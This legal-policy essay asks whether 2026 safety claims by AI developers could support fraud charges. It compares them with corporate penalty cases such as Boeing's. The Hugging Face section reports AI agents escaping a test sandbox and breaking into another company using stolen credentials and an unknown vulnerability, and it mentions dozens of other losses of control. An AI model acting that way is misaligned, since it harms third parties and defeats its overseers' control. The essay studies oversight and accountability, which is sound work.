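To prove a crime of deception, federal prosecutors must show that someone misrepresented a specific fact, that the person knew the truth, and that the deception could affect an agency's work. In 2026, critics challenged safety statements by OpenAI and Anthropic in three public disputes. In each, at least one of those elements is missing from the public evidence.

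### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" safety framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

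OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

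Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. It also questioned the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The two sides disagree mainly about what the framework required, which makes a criminal case very weak. It is hard to prove that someone knowingly lied about following a rule if the rule can honestly be read two ways. OpenAI also published its reading alongside the model, where critics could attack it. It addressed its statements to the public, and no federal agency is known to have relied on them for a decision about the model.

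OpenAI's claim about autonomy is easier to test. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure related abilities, and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Its claim was therefore about test results, and a prosecutor would need a contradictory result to show it was false. The Midas Project argued only that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, not that OpenAI knew the model had it.

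The group has a better argument under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and excuses a wrong statement about compliance only if it was both sincere and reasonable. OpenAI wrote the framework, so it's fair to hold the company responsible for unclear drafting. The clarification is also suspicious because it arrived on the same day as the model it exempts. But if the original text supported OpenAI's reading, the good-faith exception would probably protect the company. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

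### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

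A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

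California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, that it lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told the company.

The suit is civil, and the complaint's caption cites two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following) forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The caption does not cite SB 53, but that law could still matter, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under section 17200 if it violates another statute. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from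 the practices he calls risky. The civil suit does not rule out a criminal inquiry, which authorities often keep secret until they bring charges.

According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain the models. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models during testing, broke its own internal policies, and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak to contain the models.

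OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. Pusateri's statement is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI ignores the danger, but it doesn't address whether the company's assurances were accurate when it gave them.

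Some of the assurances are too vague to support a fraud charge. People can disagree about whether a test was under "strict control", just as they can about whether a product is "safe". Florida faces the same problem in a June 2026 suit that, according to its Attorney General, accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users of ChatGPT's safety. "Constant oversight" is more specific, because OpenAI's logs should show whether anyone or anything was monitoring a particular test. The company might still argue that software was doing the monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests.

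The complaint is also ambiguous about what OpenAI knew. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI missed the signs, it was careless, but if it recognized them and kept promising constant oversight, it was lying. Bonta may not have to prove which happened, because a practice generally violates the Unfair Competition Law if it was likely to deceive the public, whereas a federal prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI recognized the signs.

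The complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which may be the most useful evidence on that point. Its value depends on when the company learned of each incident and what it said publicly afterwards. If the people who approved an assurance of constant oversight had just read reports of several escapes, a prosecutor could use those reports as prosecutors used Forkner's chat message in the Boeing case. If OpenAI discovered most of the escapes only when it searched its logs after the Hugging Face attack, they would be evidence of poor monitoring but not of a lie.

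### Refusing to answer the attorney general

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

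If Bonta is right, OpenAI may have failed to comply with the subpoenas, but open refusal is not fraud. The Supreme Court made that distinction in *Hammerschmidt*. Under it, giving an investigator a redacted document is not fraud, because the investigator can see that something is missing. Sullivan's conduct at Uber was different because he approved false statements to the Federal Trade Commission. The introduction to the California complaint does not allege that OpenAI gave Bonta's office a false record or told it that an incomplete list was complete. Even if OpenAI had done so, the federal offences would not normally apply, because Bonta's office is a state office.

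OpenAI may not have had a duty to report most of the 80 incidents. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also qualify, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's server might meet neither condition. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to report any escape from a test environment, even if no one is hurt.

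### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

The dispute over Anthropic is about how much its AI models speed up its own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could make dangerous advances faster than outsiders can assess them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

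The factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had recently revised the threshold.

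METR's staff read a private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

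Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Shortly before METR's review, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones.

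Of the three disputes, this one has the best evidence of what a company knew, because Anthropic wrote down its doubts in a private version of the same report. But the public statement is hard to call false, because the company's best estimate was below two and it told the public so. It left out how close the estimate was to two and how easily it could be wrong, so someone who read "not yet" would reasonably assume that Anthropic was fairly sure. Under the reasoning of *Omnicare*, an opinion can mislead by leaving out facts like these about its basis.

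There is also evidence against any plan to deceive. Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the comparison. The public report also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company seems to have worded its conclusion more reassuringly than its analysis justified, which deserves criticism but falls well short of fraud.

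METR's later findings don't show that the August statement was false either. In a separate assessment, its evaluators concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. That estimate covers a later date and measures how fast the models improved, whereas the August statement was about how much AI assistance sped up the research.

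Federal prosecutors would also be unable to point to an agency that Anthropic had misled. The factor of two mattered mainly to whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold, which the company decided itself. Under SB 53, California's attorney general would not need to show that a federal agency was misled, but would have to show that the wording was materially misleading about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. METR's agreement that the risk was low would help Anthropic on catastrophic risk, but METR's doubts about the threshold could hurt the company on compliance.

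### Employees who could expose a false statement

The public learned about Anthropic's private doubts because Anthropic showed them to an evaluator. A developer that was deliberately lying would not do that. Hugging Face could report the attack on its own servers, but no outsider would notice if a company tested a model privately and hid the score. The employees who ran the test would be the most likely to know. Volkswagen's scheme collapsed when one of its employees told California's regulators about the software.

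SB 53 protects those of these employees who are responsible for managing serious risks. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

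A dispute at OpenAI shows why that gap could matter. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

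Neither account involves a lie to a regulator, so the dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI told one. The public statements are also not enough to judge who is right about the policies. A company has good reasons to punish employees who mishandle its secrets, but it could also use those reasons as a pretext for silencing someone. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside OpenAI. If they were right, an employee who found a hidden test result might be less willing to report it, whatever the real cause of the firings.

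SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no financial reward like the roughly $30 million that Brendan Delaney received for exposing eClinicalWorks. An AI researcher who came forward would risk a highly paid job and get little in return except legal protection against being fired.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its private data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

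METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was based entirely on the company's internal risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in it that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, although it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR had much wider access and controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could still redact non-public information.

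Anthropic used that power to remove most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was allowed to describe where important redactions were, but readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

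Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing a method for faster AI research could make the danger worse. But it justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, not from a government, because the full assessment could go to officials bound to keep it confidential. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A subpoena would also change the company's legal position, because the false-statement offence covers investigations by congressional committees. A false answer would be made to an official body, whereas the August report was not.

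Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the public version in response, and METR (2026) updated its review to cover them.

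Reviews like METR's are much less likely to catch a company that is hiding evidence. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to trust the records and interviews Anthropic provided. There is no sign that Anthropic abused that trust. But Volkswagen's own records of its official emissions tests would have looked excellent too, and it took independent road tests to expose the cheating.

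Companies also decide how much scrutiny to invite. METR's review happened because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to help oversee the company, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Lying to an evaluator such as METR is not in itself lying to the government, but it could become a federal crime if the evaluator's report went to a federal agency, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that knowingly gave the evaluator false test records for such a report could be guilty of causing a false statement, even if the evaluator didn't know the records were false.

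### Audits designed to detect deception

A formal audit would give outsiders more power to check what a company tells them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but at higher levels they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation, including its internal models and how it makes safety decisions. Only at the fourth level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

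The proposal treats the first level, the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So for now, even a good audit might not rule out that a company had deceived the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also try to keep companies from controlling their auditors. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work on standard terms, so that a developer could not shop around for a lenient firm. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could take away their accreditation. These rules address a serious weakness today, which is that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

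There are practical objections. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and expanding auditing rapidly could produce auditors who merely tick boxes. Models also change so fast that an accurate finding can become misleading within weeks. The proposal would attach conditions to each finding and automatically withdraw the finding if those conditions no longer held. This is a good idea because it would stop regulators from relying on an old result after a company had retrained a model. FAA evaluators relied on an outdated description of MCAS in much the same way.

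Without waiting for the highest level of audit, governments could make lying riskier by requiring developers to keep a complete, tamper-resistant log of every dangerous-capability test, including when it ran, what it found and who received the result. A company could still publish a misleading score, but auditors could ask about tests missing from the public report. Prosecutors would also have a dated record of who knew what, the kind of evidence that determined the strength of their earlier cases.

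## Deterrence when deaths lead only to fraud charges and settlements

Good records make it more likely that a company will be punished for a lie, but deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. In the standard version of the model that the economist Gary Becker introduced in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a penalty deters if the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty exceeds the gain from the crime. If a lie saves a company $100 million and prosecutors punish one such lie in four, the penalty must exceed $400 million for lying to lose money on average.

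### What Boeing saved and what it paid

Boeing's fine in 2021 was $243.6 million, exactly what the company estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The U.S. Department of Justice calculated the fine under the federal sentencing guidelines by multiplying Boeing's gain by a culpability factor. The factor could be anywhere from 1 to 2, and prosecutors used 1. A fine equal to the gain removes the profit from lying only if punishment is certain.

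The fine was less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion total in the 2021 DPA. Of the rest, $1.77 billion was for airlines that had lost money while they could not fly the MAX, and $500 million was for relatives of the people who died. Boeing could subtract whatever it had already paid the airlines, so the total does not show how much the DPA added to Boeing's costs.

The NPA of 2025 needs similar care. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest an additional $1.1 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) shows what that sum contains:

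- **A new fine of $243.6 million.** The agreement gives the penalty as $487.2 million, but half of that is the fine Boeing had paid in 2021.
- **$444.5 million for the families**, divided equally among the victims' estates. That is about $1.28 million for each person who died.
- **At least $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programs.** Boeing could count spending from July 2024, ten months before it signed, so some of this money may already have been spent.

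Only the fine is purely a punishment. The payments to families are compensation, and a company that builds airliners has to spend money on safety anyway.

The table shows the probability of punishment at which each amount would cancel out a gain of $243.6 million. The last row uses the maximum fine that the victims' families calculated.

| Amount counted as the penalty | Total | Chance of punishment needed to break even |
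|---|---|---|
| The 2021 fine | $243.6 million | 100% |
| Both fines | $487.2 million | 50% |
| Both fines and both payments to families | $1.43 billion | 17% |
| Everything in the 2021 DPA | $2.51 billion | 10% |
| The families' maximum fine | $24.78 billion | 1% |

Nobody knows the chance of being punished for misleading a regulator. The nearest estimate is for fraud by large public companies. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, studied what came to light after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed and its clients had to hire new auditors. It concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. At that rate, Boeing's fine would have had to be about $731 million for the expected penalty to equal the gain from the fraud.

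The chance of punishment was probably much lower for a lie about MCAS. The FAA evaluators learned of its wider speed range only after the Lion Air crash, and might never have learned of it without a crash. So when the two pilots kept quiet in 2016, their chance of being punished was little more than the chance of a crash, which they had no reason to think was high.

Detection does not guarantee a conviction either. Boeing (2024) pointed out in a court filing that Judge O'Connor had himself found that a key prosecution witness, the FAA official Forkner was accused of deceiving, was not credible.

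The size of Boeing's gain is also open to dispute. The families put it at $3.0 billion, based on Boeing's profits from the MAX. If they are right, Boeing would have kept about $2.5 billion after paying its two fines, even if punishment had been certain. Their figure overstates what the lie was worth, because many airlines would have bought the plane even with simulator training. But $243.6 million may be too low, since it covers only training costs and leaves out any sales Boeing would have lost, or discounts it would have given, if it had told the truth.

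Becker's model fits a company better than the employees who lie for it. Forkner worried about being blamed for losing the Level B rating, and he would not have paid Boeing's fine. A larger corporate fine would deter someone in his position only indirectly, if it leads managers to supervise what their staff tell regulators.

### Why the fine reflected savings and not deaths

Section 3571(d) of Title 18 raises the usual $500,000 limit on a company's fine to twice the gain or loss from the crime. Boeing's limit was $487.2 million, twice what it saved on training. To raise that limit because of the deaths, prosecutors would have had to prove that the deaths were a loss caused by the crime.

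Prosecutors would have had to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the deception led to the deaths. The Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that this standard applies to any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. Judge O'Connor had already ruled that the deception led to the deaths, but he only had to find this more likely than not.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told O'Connor that it could not meet the higher standard, despite about 200 interviews and more than 15 million documents. At trial, it would have presented much the same evidence as it had against Forkner, and no evidence of what caused the crashes. It warned that jurors might not accept even the $243.6 million gain, in which case the maximum fine could fall to $500,000. Prosecutors could not charge Boeing with federal manslaughter because the offence applies only in places under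 special federal jurisdiction, and they said Boeing's crime had not occurred in one.

The families thought prosecutors should have measured the loss. Cassell (2024), in *Follow-Up from the Victims’ Families on a Fine and Related Issues*, explained their figure of $24.8 billion, which they reached as follows:

1. They valued each of the 346 lives at about $10.5 million, the figure the Department of Transportation used in 2018 to decide whether safety measures were worth their cost. That came to about $3.63 billion.
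2. They added $8.757 billion for the losses of Boeing's airline customers, for a total of $12.39 billion.
3. They doubled the total, as section 3571(d) allows, to get $24.78 billion.

The families suggested suspending $14 billion to $22 billion of the total if Boeing spent that money on an independent monitor and on safety. In a court filing the next month, they used a lower cost for each death and calculated a maximum of $22.3 billion.

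The value placed on the lives is easier to challenge than the rest of the calculation. The Department of Transportation bases its figure on what people will pay to reduce small risks, not on money that anyone lost. Section 3571(d) allows a fine of twice the "gross loss" when a crime causes "pecuniary loss", meaning a loss of money. Cassell argued that "gross loss" includes more than money, but acknowledged that at least one district court had disagreed.

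Basing a fine on the airlines' losses is easier to defend, because Boeing had agreed in the DPA to compensate the airlines for "direct pecuniary harm". Those losses alone would have allowed a fine of $17.5 billion. But the airlines lost money because regulators grounded the MAX after the crashes, so prosecutors would still have had to prove that the deception led to the crashes.

O'Connor was later confident that prosecutors would win at trial because Boeing had confessed to the conspiracy. But Boeing never admitted that the conspiracy killed anyone, so prosecutors might have won a conviction easily and still been unable to get the larger fine.

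### Toyota, General Motors and PG&E

Two carmakers paid more than Boeing in cases that involved fewer deaths. In March 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement on one count of wire fraud. Some of its cars had accelerated unexpectedly because floor mats trapped the accelerator or because the pedal stuck. A 2009 crash near San Diego killed four people. Toyota admitted misleading customers about both problems, and it also concealed information from NHTSA.

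In September 2015, General Motors agreed to pay $900 million over an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM had known since the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, but it did not tell NHTSA until February 2014, although regulations required it to do so within five days. Prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud, then deferred both charges. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

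Toyota and GM paid more because prosecutors could use forfeiture, in which the government takes money connected with a crime, and not because prosecutors had found a way to charge them for the deaths. Both companies had sold cars to people they were accused of misleading, so prosecutors could point to the money from those sales. A conspiracy to obstruct the FAA evaluators has no such obvious proceeds.

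In November 2018, a power line owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, started the Camp Fire. In June 2020, the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. It was fined about $3.5 million, the maximum, because California generally limits felony fines to $10,000 per count before surcharges.

| Company | Deaths | Main charges | Payment in the criminal case, excluding compensation |
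|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Number disputed | Wire fraud | $1.2 billion |
| General Motors | 124 accepted by its fund | Concealment from NHTSA, wire fraud | $900 million |
| Boeing | 346 | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | $487.2 million |
| PG&E | 84 | Involuntary manslaughter | About $3.5 million |

A homicide conviction does not by itself lead to a large penalty. PG&E was convicted of homicide and paid about $41,000 for each death, compared with $1.4 million for Boeing and $7.3 million for GM. If prosecutors had been able to convict Boeing of 346 counts of manslaughter, the ordinary federal limit of $500,000 per count would have allowed a fine of $173 million, less than Boeing's first fine for fraud.

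A homicide charge could also have increased the amount Boeing paid. Prosecutors would have had to prove that Boeing caused the crashes, and the same proof would have helped them seek a fine of twice the resulting losses. Such sums can be large. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts of manslaughter, along with environmental crimes and obstructing Congress, and agreed to pay $4 billion. The oil spill had caused vast losses, and few people doubted the cause.

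An earlier case against PG&E shows that prosecutors' worry about a $500,000 maximum was realistic. After a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people, prosecutors sought a fine of up to $562 million based on gain or loss, but dropped that request during jury deliberations. The jury convicted PG&E on six counts, including obstructing the federal accident investigation, and the judge fined it $3 million, or $500,000 per count.

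### What researchers have found about corporate settlements

In October 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that between 10 and 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the Justice Department before. Boeing was one of these companies. Its 2021 deferred prosecution agreement listed a 1989 conviction over confidential military planning documents, a 2006 non-prosecution agreement over procurement fraud, and a 2015 civil settlement with the FAA over safety and quality.

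Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021), found that repeat offending by public companies was rising. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders, yet their fines were smaller as a share of revenue and market value. This fits the complaint that big companies treat fines as a business expense. It doesn't prove that lenient settlements cause repeat offending, because a company with 150,000 employees has many more chances to break the law than one with 500. Researchers would need to compare similar companies that received different treatment, which is difficult because prosecutors don't offer deferred prosecution agreements at random.

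Prosecutors who settle with a company also tend not to charge individuals. Brandon Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) examined 306 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged officers or employees in only 34 percent of the cases.

Share prices provide the best evidence that the real punishment exceeds the fines, at least for some lies. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies that US authorities had pursued for misleading financial statements between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies' market value fell by far more than the legal penalties could explain. The researchers attributed much of the fall to damaged reputation, which they estimated cost the companies over seven times as much as all the legal penalties combined.

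That result may not carry over to lies told to safety regulators. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 environmental violations in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). The companies' market value also fell, but only by about as much as the legal penalties, so damage to their reputations seems to have cost them little. This is probably because investors and customers avoid a company that has cheated them, whereas pollution mostly hurts other people. An AI developer that hides a dangerous capability is closer to the polluter, because its customers get a model that works as well as they expected and the danger falls mainly on strangers.

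### Boeing's losses outside the criminal case

The fines were a small part of what Boeing lost. The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing estimated in its own accounts that the grounding would cost it $8.757 billion in concessions to customers. That figure, which the families used for the airlines' losses, was 18 times the two fines combined. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, though the pandemic was also a cause. In the two trading days after the second crash, Boeing's market value fell by more than $25 billion.

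Families have also won large sums in court. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) reports that a Chicago jury awarded $29 million in August 2026 to the family of Michael Ryan, a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash. The families' appeal over the dismissed criminal case is named for his widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan. In May, another Chicago jury had awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. Together, the two verdicts come to about a third of the 2021 fine. Boeing settled most of the other claims on undisclosed terms, so the total it has paid is unknown. Applying the verdict amounts to all 346 deaths would overstate the total, since Cassell expected Boeing to argue that the Lion Air families had settled for less.

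A company that foresaw losses on this scale would have had an overwhelming reason to tell the evaluators about MCAS, and a larger fine would have added little to that reason.

But Boeing suffered these losses because its planes crashed, not because it lied. Boeing made this distinction itself in its 2024 filing, arguing that it had accepted responsibility for the accidents because MCAS's design contributed to them, while the charged conduct concerned what employees told the evaluators about training. On that view, Boeing would have owed the families compensation even if it had told the evaluators everything. The threat of such claims gives a company a reason to build a safer plane, but a much weaker reason to be honest about a plane it already believes is safe.

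Civil courts can punish deception separately through punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. In the Ethiopian Airlines cases, the families agreed in 2021 not to seek them, and Boeing accepted liability in return. The families no longer had to prove fault, but no jury would decide how much Boeing should pay as punishment for the deception.

When a lie causes no visible disaster, even these indirect costs disappear. No crash alerted Magellan's customers that their lead tests read too low. A developer might conceal that its model gives good advice to people planning fraud or making poisons. If a few more crimes succeed each month, scattered across many countries, nobody might connect them with the model, let alone with a test score the developer left out of a report.

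### Linking the punishment for a lie to its danger

Congress has already tied the penalty for some reporting crimes to deaths. Section 30170 of Title 49, passed in 2000 after deadly failures of Firestone tires, raises the maximum sentence for a false-statement offence from five years to 15 if the offence concerns required vehicle-safety reports. The person must have specifically intended to mislead the government about a defect that has caused death or serious injury.

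Prosecutors using this law, Section 30170, have to show that the defect killed or injured someone, but not that the lie did. An equivalent law for aircraft would have avoided the causal question that limited the Boeing case, but it would not have covered most of the deception. Section 30170 refers to defects that "have caused" death or injury, and no one had died when Forkner emailed the evaluators asking them to remove MCAS. An equivalent law would cover only what the second pilot told the evaluators after the Lion Air crash.

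The law also has a safe harbour that spares people the longer sentence if they correct the report within a reasonable time and did not know, when they lied, that the lie would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury. This encourages people to come forward, which may save more lives than prosecuting them. Prosecutors can use section 30170 only if the Secretary of Transportation asks them to, and they did not charge Toyota or GM under it.

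A similar law for AI would work well for incident reports, because an executive who lied about a model that had already caused a death would risk a much longer sentence. The law would do nothing about a false report on a new model, when the truth could still prevent harm. Lawmakers could address this by basing the sentence on risk instead. The federal sentencing guidelines already recommend a harsher sentence for fraud that involved a conscious or reckless risk of death, whether or not anyone died. The families of the 737 MAX crash victims asked for that increase, but the rejected plea agreement did not include it.

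Personal certification would put more pressure on senior managers. At the end of the NPA's two-year term, Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the company has reported any evidence of fraud it learned of, and the chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify that it has met its compliance obligations. The U.S. Department of Justice specified in the agreement that each certificate is a material statement under section 1001. A manager who knowingly signed a false one would find it hard to argue that it was immaterial or that someone else had made it.

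These certificates concern Boeing's conduct under the agreement, not the safety of its planes, and they come too late to help with any particular decision. A certificate signed by an AI developer's executives before each release would be more useful.

Toyota and GM both had independent monitors, who are supposed to catch what executives miss, but Boeing got only a consultant of its own choosing. When O'Connor asked how that consultant would stop a culture of fraud, the government answered that the consultant would work "next to Boeing" and report back. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas concluded that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. The families had also argued that the time limit for charging Boeing had run out. If so, the non-prosecution agreement would have little force, because the government could not revive the case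 even if Boeing broke its promises.

A monitor doesn't guarantee safety either. PG&E had a monitor and was on federal probation for the San Bruno crimes when its power line started the Camp Fire. But that monitor was appointed mainly because of gas pipelines, so the case supports giving monitors a broad remit more than it supports doing without them.

Prosecuting executives would probably deter more than any of these measures, because a company cannot serve an executive's prison sentence, but it is also the hardest to achieve. The U.S. Department of Justice said it lacked the evidence to prove that anyone at Boeing other than the two technical pilots had joined the conspiracy. Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive at the time of both crashes, paid $1 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission over statements about the MAX's safety, according to Clifford Law Offices' *Boeing Crash Victims'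 Families Sent Prosecution Requests to DOJ*. He had earned $23 million in 2018, or about $1 million every 16 days.

### Million-dollar caps and harms too large to pay for

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for every developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

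Deterrence depends on what a company gains by lying, not on how easily its revenue could cover the penalty. Suppose a developer expects $10 million a week from a new model, and an honest report would delay the release by four weeks. Lying is then worth up to $40 million. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out, a single $1 million penalty would leave the developer up to $39 million ahead. If the attorney general caught one such lie in three, the penalty would have to be $120 million to cancel the expected gain, which would take 120 separate violations at the $1 million maximum.

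European fines are large enough to change that calculation. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. That would outweigh a $40 million gain even if the Commission caught only one lie in 37. But the Commission can impose less than the maximum, and the fine covers only information supplied to the Commission.

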